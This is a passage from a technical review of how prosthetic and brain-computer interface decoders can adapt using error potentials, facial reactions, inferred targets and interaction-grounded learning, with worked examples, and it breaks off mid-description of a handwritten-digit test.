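*Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known attempt at learning. Twelve able-bodied people watched a device try to reach a target whose location only they knew. The device was first a cursor on a row of nine squares, then a simulated robot arm with 13 possible positions, and finally a real robot arm two metres away. Participants silently judged each movement as right or wrong, without steering the device.

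To train the classifier, the experimenters showed each person about 350 movements and made roughly 20% of them go the wrong way. Because the software had the target during this phase, it could label every movement. On average, the EEG after wrong movements differed from the EEG after correct ones by a positive peak at about 300 milliseconds and a negative peak at about 500. The classifier worked in three steps:

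1. It took the signals from eight electrodes between 200 and 800 milliseconds after the movement began, which gave 312 numbers.
2. It kept the numbers that best separated wrong from correct movements for that person, about 36 of them.
3. It sorted the movement into "error" or "correct" with linear discriminant analysis, the method that also appears in EMG control.

This training took 25 minutes on average. In live use, the classifier was right about 73% to 74% of the time.

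The controller then started from random movements, without access to the target. After each movement it received a reward r of −1 if the classifier detected an error and +1 otherwise. It learned by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good each action a is in each position s:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here s′ is the new position, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α was 0.1 and the discount factor γ was 0.4. Suppose the cursor moves left from the same square twice and earns +1 each time. If we ignore the term for later rewards, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.19. A false alarm on the third try cuts it to 0.07, which still favours moving left.

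In 100 movements, the devices reached about 12 targets, compared with about 2 for a device that moved at random. They also learned more correct movements than they would have from random rewards. The robot arms did as well on targets that weren't used to train the classifier, so the classifier had not merely memorised which directions were wrong.

Random movement and random reward are weak baselines, so the comparison shows that the EEG carried usable information, but not that it works better than a button or an ordinary calibrated interface. The conditions were also favorable, since participants saved their blinks for rest periods and judged one movement every two to four seconds. Even so, nine other people rated the workload at 47 out of 100 for the real arm and 28 for the cursor, so silent judging takes some effort.

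Error potentials are easiest to use when a device makes one distinct choice at a time. *Online Adaptation of a c-VEP Brain-Computer Interface* (Spüler, Rosenstiel and Bogdan, 2012) used them to adapt a speller that people controlled through their brain responses to visual patterns. The speller averaged 96% accuracy in live use.

### Why most detected errors can be false

A classifier that is right 80% of the time sounds like a good judge, but its alarms become less trustworthy as the device improves. Suppose that it recognises 80% of errors and 80% of successes, and that a prosthetic hand makes the right movement 90% of the time. In 100 movements there are 10 errors, and the classifier detects 8 of them. It also raises a false alarm after 18 of the 90 correct movements. So 18 of its 26 alarms, or 69%, are false. The same classifier gives very different results with other hands:

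| Movements that are correct | Errors detected, per 100 movements | False alarms, per 100 movements | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| 70% | 24 | 14 | 37% |
| 90% | 8 | 18 | 69% |
| 99% | 0.8 | 19.8 | 96% |

If the hand that is right 90% of the time cancelled every movement that set off an alarm, it would fail 20 times in 100 movements instead of 10, because it would block 18 correct movements and let 2 errors through.

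Learning tolerates classifier errors better because it can average over repeated tries. In this example, a correct action sets off an alarm 20% of the time and a wrong one 80%. If an alarm counts as a reward of −1 and no alarm as +1, correct actions average +0.6 and wrong ones −0.6. If the device tries an action five times in the same situation and judges it by the majority of the rewards, it misjudges the action 5.8% of the time. With 15 tries, that falls to 0.4%. Averaging is how a robot arm can learn decent routes from a classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time.

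Averaging removes only the mistakes that vary at random from one repeat to the next. Suppose fast grips startle the wearer, so that 60% of correct ones set off a false alarm. If an alarm gives a reward of −1 and no alarm gives +1, the average reward for a correct fast grip is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. A thousand repeats would make that estimate more precise, and the device would learn to avoid a movement the wearer wanted. Averaging also requires the same situation to recur, but drift keeps changing the control signal.

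### Reward signals from inside the brain

Implanted electrodes can record closer to the brain's reward system. In *A Symbiotic Brain-Machine Interface through Value-Based Decision Making*, Mahmoudi and Sanchez (2011) built an actor-critic system that used signals from one rat's brain. The actor read signals from the motor cortex and moved a robot arm in one of 12 directions. The critic read signals from the nucleus accumbens, a deep structure whose activity changes when an animal expects a reward. They trained the critic on movements labelled +1 if they were towards the target and −1 if they were away from it, and it classified 72% of new examples correctly.

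The actor started with random settings. After the first 16 of the 40 test trials, it brought the arm to the target every time, whereas with random feedback it got there only once. But the arm had only one target, so an actor that always chose forward, right and up would have succeeded without using signals from the motor cortex. The experiment is evidence that the critic's feedback can teach a movement, but not that it can keep a decoder matched to changing intentions. Mahmoudi and Sanchez tested new targets and reorganised brain signals only in simulation, where they computed the feedback from the arm's direction instead of decoding it.

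Prins, Sanchez and Prasad (2014), in *A confidence metric for using neurobiological feedback in actor-critic reinforcement learning*, tested how errors in the critic's feedback affect the decoder. They used motor cortex recordings from one marmoset in a two-choice task and had software supply the feedback at an accuracy they set. When the feedback was right 90% of the time, the decoder chose correctly in 77% of trials. They describe the critic's accuracy as an upper limit on the decoder's.

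The learning rule probably explains why this seems to contradict the arithmetic of averaging. In the runs that Prins and colleagues show, wrong feedback on one trial could make the next choice wrong, whereas Iturrate's controller moved each estimate only a tenth of the way towards the latest result. Slower learning is less affected by noise but needs more trials, and each of these simulations had only 97.

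Prins and colleagues proposed a different remedy: skipping the update whenever the critic had low confidence in its judgement. This raised the decoder's accuracy from 77% to 83%. When the feedback was right only half the time, and so carried no information, accuracy rose from 50% to 63%. However, the simulation set confidence high exactly when the feedback was correct, so the confidence value supplied the information that the feedback lacked. Prins and colleagues suggest that a real critic could estimate confidence from a signal's distance to the classifier's dividing line, but acknowledge that this would not catch confident mistakes.

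Rouanne, Costecalde and colleagues (2022) tried something similar with a decoded signal in *Unsupervised adaptation of an ECoG based brain–computer interface using neural correlates*. They used recordings from a 28-year-old man with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs), who had two implants over the brain areas that handle movement and touch. He had controlled a cursor in two dimensions and a virtual exoskeleton with four movements. An error potential follows a distinct event, so they argue that a cursor that changes course ten times a second is unlikely to evoke one at every step. They therefore trained a decoder to estimate continuously whether the device was doing what the man intended.

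This performance decoder was weak. It ranked a randomly chosen correct moment above a randomly chosen wrong one 57% of the time for the exoskeleton and 65% for the cursor, compared with 50% for guessing. Keeping only the moments with clear scores raised its accuracy to about 71%, still far from the perfect confidence in the marmoset simulations.

Rouanne and colleagues turned these judgements into labels for a new control decoder. If a moment seemed correct, they labelled it with the movement that the exoskeleton had made. If it seemed wrong, they used the second most likely movement. For the cursor, they kept only the moments that seemed correct. Nearly two-thirds of the resulting labels were right. The new decoders then did this well on other sessions:

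| Labels used to train the new decoder | Exoskeleton (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Cursor (0 is no relation to the target's direction, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Labels from the performance decoder | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Labels after shuffling the performance decoder's output | 0.52 | 0.00 |

The shuffled condition makes this a stronger test than most because it shows that the gain depended on what the performance decoder read. But the test was a simulation on recorded data, so the man could not respond to the new decoder's mistakes.

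Other researchers have looked for reward signals in the motor cortex, since one implant could then supply both commands and feedback. In *Paradigm Shift in Sensorimotor Control Research and Brain Machine Interface Control*, Zhao, Hessburg and colleagues (2018) showed two monkeys how much juice they would earn before each trial. A classifier used motor cortex activity after the cue to distinguish rewarded from unrewarded trials with 70% to 80% accuracy. Switching between two movement decoders on this basis reduced velocity errors in recorded data by 7% to 15%, compared with a single decoder. *Reward Expectation Modulates Local Field Potentials, Spiking Activity and Spike-Field Coherence* (An, Yadav and colleagues, 2019) studied reward expectation in four monkeys and proposed using such signals in an interface that updates itself. But the cue in Zhao's experiment came before the movement, so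 the classifier detected the monkeys' expectation of juice, not their judgement of what the device had done.

### A simulated arm trained on recorded EEG

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) applied error potentials to a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting nearby objects. The arm received a graded reward of 1 − p, where p is the probability of an error that a neural network estimated from the EEG. The system added this reward, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to ordinary rewards for success and penalties for collisions.

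Kim and colleagues compared EEG feedback with sparse rewards, which covered only success and collisions, and dense rewards, which added a hand-designed score for staying close to an ideal path. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with EEG feedback, 54% with dense rewards and none with sparse rewards.

The arm was trained on replayed EEG from an existing dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot. Something in the simulation must therefore have determined which of the arm's movements should get an error response, a judgement that a real user would have to make. No arm was trained on scrambled EEG for comparison, so it is hard to separate the benefit of the brain responses from the benefit of getting some reward at every step.

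### Reading faces

Facial expressions can be read with a webcam, which is much easier to use every day than an EEG cap. *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) tested them in a simulation where a prosthetic hand had to choose the right grip for an object. The only user was well practised and was told to be as expressive as possible. Ten times a second, the software located 23 points around the eyebrows and mouth and estimated how much reward would follow that expression. The user could also press a button, which gave a reward of −5 and sent the hand back to choose again.

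In the hardest test, each of 15 attempts involved a new object. The face-reading system needed an average of 137 button presses, compared with 624 for a system that learned from the button alone. With only two grips, though, the button-only system did better.

The larger result depends heavily on the set-up. The button-only system had to learn which grip suited each object, and no object appeared twice. The face-reading system received no information about the object. It learned to run through the grips until the user looked pleased, and then to move forward. This is useful, but the user has to approve every grasp, and the expression works more like a command than a score the hand could use to learn to choose grips by itself.

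In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict measures such as reward from the faces of people watching an agent perform a task imperfectly. They then used live reactions to improve the agent at that task, and used the network in a new task to judge a robot arm's movements. The participants only watched, so their faces did not show the strain of operating a wearable device.

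### Error, surprise, effort or attention?

An error potential is useful as a reward only if it reflects what the user wanted. Iturrate and colleagues offer some good evidence that it does. Their classifier could not distinguish leftward from rightward movements, so eye movements are an unlikely explanation for its success. Its accuracy also stayed about the same throughout each run, although errors were common at the start and rarer later. If the brain had been responding only to rare events, accuracy should have been poor at the start.

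But Iturrate and colleagues describe the response as one to actions that do not match the user's expectations. In their experiment, the movement the user expected was nearly always the one the user wanted. In daily life, the two can differ. A wearer whose hand has failed to rotate for a month may no longer be surprised by the failure, and may be startled when it finally works. Repetition could also weaken reward signals recorded by implants. Mahmoudi and Sanchez warn that the nucleus accumbens adapts to familiar goals and may then provide less feedback.

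Effort and movement are harder to rule out as explanations when the user is also in control. Zhao and colleagues concede that reward may not be the only cause of the differences they found, since a monkey may intend to move faster for more juice. The man in Rouanne's study was imagining movements throughout, so a decoder might have picked up which movement he was attempting instead of his reaction to the result. For the exoskeleton, Rouanne and colleagues balanced the movements across correct and wrong moments. This accounts for the type of movement, but he may still have tried harder when things went wrong.

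A user's inattention can also distort the reward. Rusev, Yordanov and colleagues (2025), in *NEuroMOrphic Neural-Response Decoding System for Adaptive and Personalized Neuro-Prosthetics' Control*, trained a "satisfaction" decoder on recordings from a patient with tetraplegia who made an avatar walk or stand still. They labelled a moment satisfactory if the avatar was following the instruction on the screen, and never asked the patient. They point out that a mismatch between the avatar's action and the instruction could come from a faulty decoder or from a tired or distracted patient. In the second case, the device would be learning from the patient's lapse of attention.

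Their results also suggest that the satisfaction decoder relied partly on being given the instructed movement, which would not be available in daily use. When it received that movement along with the brain signals, its accuracy was about 75%, where guessing would give 50%. When it received the control decoder's prediction instead, accuracy fell to 63% in one session and 56% in the other. A decoder given the instructed movement can find errors by comparing it with the patient's command, without detecting any reaction to the outcome. Other training methods raised accuracy with the control decoder's prediction to 68% and 64% at best.

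### Who decided what counts as an error

In nearly all of these experiments, the experimenters supplied the link between a reaction and success or failure. They knew the target or the instruction, so they could label the reactions before the device learned from them. Veeriah's system got this link from a button that always meant "bad". *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an earlier approach by Broekens that assigned fixed numbers to facial expressions.

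The user therefore still needs a calibration session, although perhaps a less demanding one. Rouanne and colleagues argue that a decoder with only two outputs, right and wrong, should be easier to retrain than one that controls many movements. Their decoder also worked on sessions it had not been trained on, which suggests that the signal was at least partly stable over several weeks. Kim and colleagues tested their network on people whose EEG was not in its training data, so labels from one group may be usable for another.

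Neither approach lets a device used at home detect that its user's reactions have changed meaning. Some later methods try to work without labelled reactions, but Rusev and colleagues favour the more direct solution of asking patients whether they are satisfied.

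## Using known goals to work out what the user meant

A device can sometimes label a user's signals without asking, because the situation shows what the person was trying to do. If a prosthetic hand is next to a mug, its wearer probably wants to grip the mug, and the last second of muscle activity is probably their current signal for "grip". With a list of possible goals, the device can go back and label recent control signals. These labels serve the same purpose as labels from a calibration session, but they come from ordinary use, so the device can keep collecting them as the user's signals drift.

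The methods differ in how much they assume. Some get the goal from the task itself, while the most ambitious one has to infer both the goal and which of the user's reactions means "yes".

### When the task names the goal

A user's goal is easiest to know in a game that tells them what to do. Freitag, Zbinden and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Myoelectric Control through Reinforcement Learning in a Game Environment*, built one modelled on Guitar Hero. Fifteen able-bodied people made finger movements in time with a song while electrodes recorded their forearm EMG. A classifier trained in an ordinary calibration session made the first predictions, choosing among twelve movements and rest. Twenty times a second, the game compared the classifier's prediction with the movement in the song and gave a reward of 1 for a match, −1 for a mismatch and 0 for correctly predicting rest. Rest fills much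 of the song, and in early trials without the zero reward, the classifier became biased towards not moving. After each of eight rounds, an actor-critic method retrained the classifier on data from all the rounds so far.

The tuned classifier got the whole movement right 78% of the time, compared with 36% for the original. Participants played with the original classifier again at the end, so practice does not explain the gap. In a test outside the game, accuracy rose from 43% to 60%, although one participant's accuracy fell from 22% to 17%.

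The method is called reinforcement learning, but the game in effect supplied labels as well as rewards. After a wrong prediction, the training software usually substituted a random movement and calculated the reward that movement would have earned, which is possible only when the correct movement is known. Ordinary supervised training on the same songs might therefore have worked just as well. Freitag and colleagues did not test this, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the game from that of the learning method.

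The labels also depend on accurate playing, because someone who comes in late or confuses two fingers gives the classifier a false example. The two people with the worst results had EMG that was no noisier than anyone else's, but it carried the least information about which movement the song called for. Their poor results are therefore more likely to have come from inconsistent movements than from bad recordings.

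Daily life has no song, but objects do limit what a hand can sensibly do. Context-informed incremental learning, which Campbell, Eddy, Scheme and colleagues developed in two-dimensional video games, makes use of such limits. Gagné, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Context Informed Incremental Learning Improves Myoelectric Control Performance*, moved it into virtual reality. Nine people without limb differences had five minutes to carry six virtual objects from one table to another, using their forearm muscles to select a grip. Each object accepted only certain grips. Whenever the hand was within 10 centimetres of an object, the software labelled the EMG as follows:

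- If the classifier had predicted a grip that the object accepted, the prediction became the label.
- If it had predicted anything else, the software divided the label equally among the accepted grips.

A further step adjusted the labels, mainly the doubtful ones, to agree with those of similar EMG. The classifier then retrained every two seconds.

With adaptation, people moved an average of 5.78 objects instead of 5.00 and took 31 seconds per object instead of 61. The times without adaptation had a standard deviation of 87 seconds, so a few people who struggled badly may account for much of the difference in time. Participants also rated the workload lower with adaptation, at 7.6 out of 20 against 9.0. However, the adapted classifier scored 74% on prompted gestures afterwards, against 80% for the fixed one, which makes this another case where the classifier that performed better in live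 use was less accurate on prompted gestures.

The software can use this kind of context to catch an error only if the predicted grip would not work on the object. Suppose a mug can be held with either of two grips. If the wearer tries one and the classifier predicts the other, the software records the prediction as correct and trains the classifier on the mistake.

### Working backwards from the click

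On a computer screen, the user chooses the goal, and the device can identify it once the user clicks. Retrospective target inference applies this idea to brain implants that turn motor cortex activity into cursor movement. These implants badly need such a method because their decoders can become biased over time. Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, analysed five years of recordings from a man with a spinal cord injury. After a week or two without recalibration, a decoder typically developed a constant pull in one direction about 79% as strong as his maximum effort.

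Retrospective target inference repairs the decoder in four steps:

1. The user selects something, either with a decoded click or by holding the cursor over it.
2. The software takes the cursor's position at that moment as the target of the movement that led there.
3. It discards moments when the cursor was very close to the target or was not getting closer.
4. For each remaining moment, it pairs the brain activity with an arrow from the cursor to the target. It then refits the decoder to predict these arrows.

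A bad decoder can produce good labels for its own repair because the user can see the screen. When the cursor veers off, the user steers it back, and if control is at all reasonable, the cursor eventually reaches the target. Its final position then shows where the user was trying to go throughout the approach.

But if control is too poor for the user to select anything, there is nothing to learn from. Wilson and colleagues developed a version that can work without clicks. It divides the screen into a 20-by-20 grid and estimates, fifty times a second, which cell the user was heading for. Its statistical model (a hidden Markov model) assumes that the target usually stays in the same place from one moment to the next, and that the cursor moves toward it with some random error in direction. Each estimate comes with a level of confidence, so the refit can give less weight to doubtful moments.

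They compared the methods in a simulation matched to the man's recordings, in which his brain signals drifted for 60 days:

| Decoder | Average time to reach a target on day 60 |
|---|---|
| Original decoder, with only its speed adjusted | 9.57 seconds |
| Grid method, applied once on day 60 | 7.91 seconds |
| Retrospective target inference, applied daily | 1.78 seconds |
| Grid method, applied daily | 1.50 seconds |
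| Recalibration with known targets | 1.54 seconds |

Daily updating matters because each update then starts from a decoder that still mostly works. After two months without updates, the cursor's path contains too little information about where the user wanted to go.

The man then used the grid method for 28 days, with no labelled recalibration after the first day. It consistently did better than a decoder that corrected only for changes in average activity. It also did better than one that statistically realigned new brain signals with old ones, except on the last day, when the two performed similarly in a test without live control. He was hitting experimental targets throughout, so the study did not cover everyday computer use. An earlier group had used retrospective target inference to keep cursor control stable for 30 days, also in one person.

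So far, the only test on everyday use has been offline. A second man with an implant wrote emails, browsed the web and read e-books, and Wilson and colleagues trained decoders on the recordings. The grid method generally needed less data than retrospective target inference and had a clear advantage with less than about 20 minutes of data, but neither matched training with known targets. Weighting by confidence had helped with the first man's data but made results worse with the second's. A regular user should generate enough data, since the participant in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* used his cursor for about two hours a day.

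The longest demonstration used a handwriting decoder. The review *Implanted cortical neuroprosthetics for speech and movement restoration* (2024) reports that continuous recalibration kept the decoder above 90% accuracy for more than a year without separate retraining sessions.

### Assuming that people aim straight

Using the arrows as labels also assumes that the user wants to go straight to the target at every moment. The best-known algorithm built on this assumption is ReFIT, which Gilja and colleagues published in 2012. During training, when the target is known, the software keeps the speed of each decoded movement but turns it to point at the target, and it sets the intended speed to zero once the cursor is there. For example, if the target is 3 centimetres to the right of the cursor and 4 up, and the cursor is moving right at 5 centimetres a second, the corrected label is 3 centimetres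 a second to the right and 4 up. This has the same speed but points at the target. In two monkeys, the algorithm halved the time needed to reach a target.

The assumption can work even when the decoder starts out behaving randomly. Orsborn and colleagues made such a decoder controllable using only the rule that the path to a target should be straight.

Assuming that the user aims straight at the target is reasonable on an empty screen, but a robotic arm may have to go around a glass to reach a plate. The user would then correctly steer sideways, and the software would mislabel that brain activity as "forwards". Wilson and colleagues' simulation could not reveal this kind of failure because their simulated user always aimed straight at the target.

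### When the device does not know what "yes" looks like

All of these methods start with a way to recognise a goal or a successful end. *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) does without that too. In a related demonstration that Grizou describes, a robot arranged cubes while a person judged its moves aloud. The person could use any word, such as "dog", to mean "correct" and any other word to mean "incorrect".

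The method tests each candidate goal for consistency. It works out which moves would have been correct under that goal and labels the user's reactions accordingly. Similar reactions should get the same label if the goal is the true one, and mixed labels if it is not.

Take a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The device knows that the user wants it to end up at either 3 or 5. The user, who wants 5, gives reaction P after a correct move and Q after a wrong one, but the device doesn't know what P and Q mean. It starts at position 2:

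| Move | Reaction | Label if the goal is 3 | Label if the goal is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | Q | wrong | wrong |
| 1 to 2 | P | correct | correct |
| 2 to 3 | P | correct | correct |
| 3 to 4 | P | wrong | correct |
| 4 to 3 | Q | correct | wrong |

If the goal is 5, P always means "correct" and Q always means "wrong". If the goal is 3, each reaction has sometimes meant "correct" and sometimes "wrong". The device therefore picks 5, and so also learns what P and Q mean.

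Real reactions, such as error potentials, are noisy and overlap, so the method scores each goal g with probabilities:

score(g) = ∏ᵢ Σₖ p(eᵢ | k, g, D₋ᵢ) × p(k | sᵢ, aᵢ, g).

Here eᵢ is the reaction to move number i, and k is either "correct" or "wrong". The last factor is the probability that label k is right for action aᵢ in position sᵢ if the goal is g. The factor before it measures how well the reaction fits the other reactions with that label. D₋ᵢ is all the data except reaction i, so that the reaction can't count as evidence for its own label.

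If the device had only moved back and forth between 3 and 4, both goals would have been consistent with the user's signals, with P meaning "correct" under one and "wrong" under the other. The moves between 1 and 3 make it possible to tell the goals apart, because each of those moves is either correct under both goals or wrong under both. Grizou and colleagues therefore have the device choose moves that help to distinguish the candidate goals, even when those moves do not lead towards the most likely one.

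### A layout it cannot solve

If the two candidate goals are now at positions 1 and 5, every step to the right is correct for 5 and wrong for 1, and every step to the left is the reverse. A user who wants 5 and gives P after success produces the same record as one who wants 1 and gives P after failure. This sign ambiguity remains however many more steps the user takes.

A different kind of action can show which signal means "wrong". If the device stops at position 3 and signals that it has arrived, it is wrong under both goals, so the user's reaction must mean "wrong". Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015) gave their cursor such an action in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*. Brain signals are stronger on average after errors, so as a further safeguard they favoured goals under which the "wrong" signals had more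 power. This works, but it gives the device some prior information about what "no" looks like.

Eight people tested the method live, without calibration, by watching a cursor on a grid of 25 squares and silently judging its moves. In 500 moves, the cursor reached an average of 6.88 correct targets and 1.50 wrong ones. The first target took 165 moves, or about nine minutes at their pace, and later ones took about 60. Results varied widely between people. The cursor reached 16 correct targets for one person, but only 2 correct and 2 wrong ones for another.

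Iturrate and colleagues then simulated an ordinary calibration on the same brain signals. It took 202 moves on average, which left time to reach only 3.97 correct targets, but also only 0.10 wrong ones. About 18% of the targets reached without calibration were wrong, compared with about 2% after it. In longer use, the time saved by skipping calibration would matter less and the wrong targets would matter more, although wrong targets might also become rarer as the decoder improved.

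Results were better in earlier simulations with recorded brain signals, where the first goal was always correct. One possible reason for the difference is that live users can be confused by cursor moves meant to gather information, and may not know how to judge them.

### When the real goal is not on the list

Grizou and colleagues acknowledge that the list of candidates must include what the user wants. In the line of five positions, if the list still contains only 3 and 5 but the user wants 4, all five reactions in the table stay the same, because every step towards 5 was also a step towards 4. The device settles on 5 and continues past 4, and the user responds with Q. By then the device treats the labels for goal 5 as true, so it labels this Q "correct" and uses it to interpret the next task.

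The rule for settling on a goal makes it hard to notice when the user's real goal is missing from the candidates. It compares the candidates only with each other, so a goal can be chosen simply because the others fit even worse. Iturrate's participants could not have this problem, since every square on the grid was a candidate. A user who changes their mind midway causes similar trouble, because no single goal then explains all the reactions. The experiment did not test this, since it assigned each target and kept it fixed until the cursor reached either that target or a wrong one. Iturrate and colleagues warn that a switch midway could greatly delay the result and corrupt the labels.

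The other methods can fail in similar ways. In the virtual reality study, accuracy on a gesture that no object called for fell from 91% to 84% after adaptation. Gagné and colleagues suspect that training on an unbalanced set of gestures was gradually erasing what the software had learned about it. A wearer who wanted to push a mug aside with an open hand would fare worse, because the software would label the attempt as some kind of grip. Retrospective target inference treats an accidental click as deliberate and trains the decoder to aim at the wrong icon. The grid method covers the whole screen, so it is unlikely to leave out a target, but it has no way to represent a user who is reading and not trying to move the cursor.

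Adding "none of these" to the list of goals would not be enough, because the method scores each goal by the labels it implies, and "none of these" implies no labels. The device could refuse to choose when even the best candidate fits poorly. But a poor fit might mean either that the user's goal is missing from the list or that the signals are noisy, since Iturrate's decoders classified only about 68% of the brain signals correctly with ordinary calibration.

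## Finding a hidden reward in unlabelled reactions

Grizou's method can learn what a user's reactions mean, but only if the user's goal is on its list of possible goals. Interaction-grounded learning, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no such list. It relies instead on knowing a way of behaving that usually fails, such as moving at random. If a reaction is rare while the device moves at random and becomes common under a policy that uses the control signal well, it probably means success.

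The setting is a contextual bandit with K actions and a reward r, either 0 or 1, that the device never observes. The device reads a context x, takes an action a, and then receives only a feedback signal y, such as the muscle activity just after the movement. From its records of x, a and y, it has to learn a policy π and a reward decoder ψ. The decoder uses the feedback signal to estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the action succeeded.

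Xie and colleagues proved that this is possible under three assumptions:

- The feedback carries information about the reward.
- Once the reward is fixed, the feedback depends on nothing else. A wearer reacts to an unwanted rotation exactly as to an unwanted grip, whatever they were trying to do.
- Random actions usually fail.

### Why maximising the decoded reward fails

Choosing the policy π and decoder ψ that together give the highest average decoded reward, V(π, ψ), does not reliably find the hidden reward, because a decoder that outputs 1 for every reaction gets a perfect score whatever the hand does.

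Banning constant decoders would leave a worse problem. Suppose a wearer tenses the forearm after wrong movements, and the decoder counts tensing as success. The decoded reward then rises as the prosthetic hand makes more wrong movements, so the device learns to make them.

Xie and colleagues therefore compare each policy with a baseline policy, π_bad, that the designer knows does badly. Choosing actions at random is the usual example. The device maximises the difference

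L(π, ψ) = V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ).

A decoder that always outputs 1 now scores 1 − 1 = 0.

To see what else the subtraction achieves, let p₁ be the decoder's average output after a success and p₀ its average output after a failure. A policy that succeeds a fraction V(π) of the time has an average decoded reward of

V(π, ψ) = V(π) p₁ + (1 − V(π)) p₀.

This step uses the second assumption. If people reacted differently to different movements, p₁ and p₀ would change with the policy. Because they don't, the same formula holds for the baseline, and subtracting one from the other gives

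L(π, ψ) = (V(π) − V(π_bad)) × (p₁ − p₀).

The first factor is the policy's true advantage over the baseline, and the second is the decoder's gap between success and failure. The device can't measure either factor separately, but it can measure their product, which is the difference between two averages of decoded feedback. Whenever the gap is positive, a higher score means a higher true success rate.

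### Scoring the four-movement hand

In an invented example, the four-movement hand has exactly one right movement each time, so random movement succeeds 25% of the time. The wearer's forearm stays relaxed after 90% of right movements and 20% of wrong ones, and tenses after the rest. A decoder that counts a relaxed forearm as success has a gap of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so a policy that is right 90% of the time scores (0.9 − 0.25) × 0.7 = 0.455.

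The device doesn't know these percentages, but it can get the same score by counting. Suppose it has made 400 random movements, of which about 100 happened to be right. The table works out the score for two combinations of policy and decoder:

| | Policy right 90% of the time, relaxed counts as success | Policy always wrong, tensing counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Random movements followed by "success" | 150 of 400 | 250 of 400 |
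| Baseline's decoded reward | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Random movements that match the policy's choice | 100 | 100 |
| Matching movements followed by "success" | 83 | 80 |
| Policy's decoded reward | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Score | 0.455 | 0.175 |

The 83 in the first column consists of 81 relaxed reactions to the 90 right movements and 2 to the 10 wrong ones.

### The inverted solution

The second column describes a hand that always does the wrong thing and a decoder that classifies the wearer's annoyance as approval. Their combined score is positive, (0 − 0.25) × (−0.7) = 0.175, because both factors are negative. The objective therefore has two peaks, one at the best policy with the best decoder and the other at the worst policy with an inverted decoder.

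In this example the correct peak is much higher than the inverted one. Random movement succeeds 25% of the time, so a policy can do up to 75 percentage points better than random but only 25 points worse. No inverted solution can score more than 0.175.

This advantage disappears if the hand can only open and close, and one of the two is always right. Random movement then succeeds half the time. A policy that is right 90% of the time scores 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The opposite policy, which opens whenever the first would close and vice versa, is right 10% of the time and scores (−0.4) × (−0.7) = 0.28. More data would not break the tie. Grizou's method has the same sign ambiguity when the two candidate goals are at opposite ends of a line.

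Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) make the general argument in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* that, for any user, one can imagine a second user who counts the first user's successes as failures and failures as successes. If the second user also reacts to success as the first reacts to failure, and vice versa, the device would record the same data from both.

With a four-movement hand, the second user would have unusual goals. Whenever the first user wants the hand to close, the second is satisfied by any movement except closing, and tenses when satisfied. Random movements would satisfy the second user 75% of the time, so the assumption that random actions usually fail rules this user out. With only two movements, the second user would be an ordinary person whose muscle patterns for "open" and "close" are swapped and who tenses when the hand does what they want.

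As Xie and colleagues pointed out in a 2022 paper, a baseline that reliably does well can settle which way round to read the decoder, just as a bad one can, provided the designer knows which kind it is. A freshly calibrated classifier might work, since most reactions to it would be reactions to success. That would resolve the ambiguity even for a hand that only opens and closes, although the device would still have to vary its movements to find a better policy. But the designer's knowledge of the baseline can go out of date. If drift pushes the classifier's accuracy below 50% and the device still treats it as good, the device will read the wearer's reactions backwards.

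The 2021 proof requires some margin between the two peaks. If π* is the best policy available and ψ* the decoder with the largest gap, Δψ*, then

(V(π*) − V(π_bad)) × Δψ* ≥ V(π_bad) + η

must hold for some η above zero. If 90% is the best that the four-movement hand can do, then 0.455 = 0.25 + η and η is 0.205. The condition is stricter than this example needs, because it allows for an inverted decoder with a gap of −1, and the worst one here has a gap of −0.7.

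### Exploring before acting

With too few data, the inverted solution can come out ahead by chance. The algorithm that Xie and colleagues proposed for live use, called E2G (Explore-Exploit Ground learning), therefore begins with a long stretch of random movement. Each round i goes as follows:

1. The device makes one random movement and records the context, the action and the feedback.
2. It searches all its random movements so far for the policy and decoder with the highest score.
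3. It follows that policy for nᵢ movements, then starts the next round.

For the first 2K²/η² rounds, nᵢ is zero, so every movement is random. In the four-movement example, this is 2 × 16 / 0.205², or about 760 movements. A weaker reaction makes this random phase longer, because η is smaller and the formula divides by its square.

The guarantee actually requires more than 760 random movements, because the supporting lemma multiplies 2K²/η² by a logarithm that the main theorem leaves out when it defines the schedule. The logarithm depends on how many policies and decoders the device chooses between, how long it will run and the acceptable risk of failure. With 1,000 policies, two decoders, 100,000 movements and a 5% risk, it is about 23, which raises the requirement to about 17,000 random movements. This is a worst-case figure, and a device might well succeed with far fewer, but without a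 guarantee that it had chosen the right peak.

E2G keeps making random movements after the first stretch. With the logarithm included, it would at first make 13 chosen movements after each random one. That number grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so reaching 26 takes four times as many random movements.

### The test on digits

Xie and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, with no prosthesis or human reactions. The context was an image of a digit, and the action was a guess at which digit it was, from 0 to 9. The feedback was another image, which showed a one if the guess was right and a zero if it was wrong. The learner wasn't told what the zeros and ones meant.

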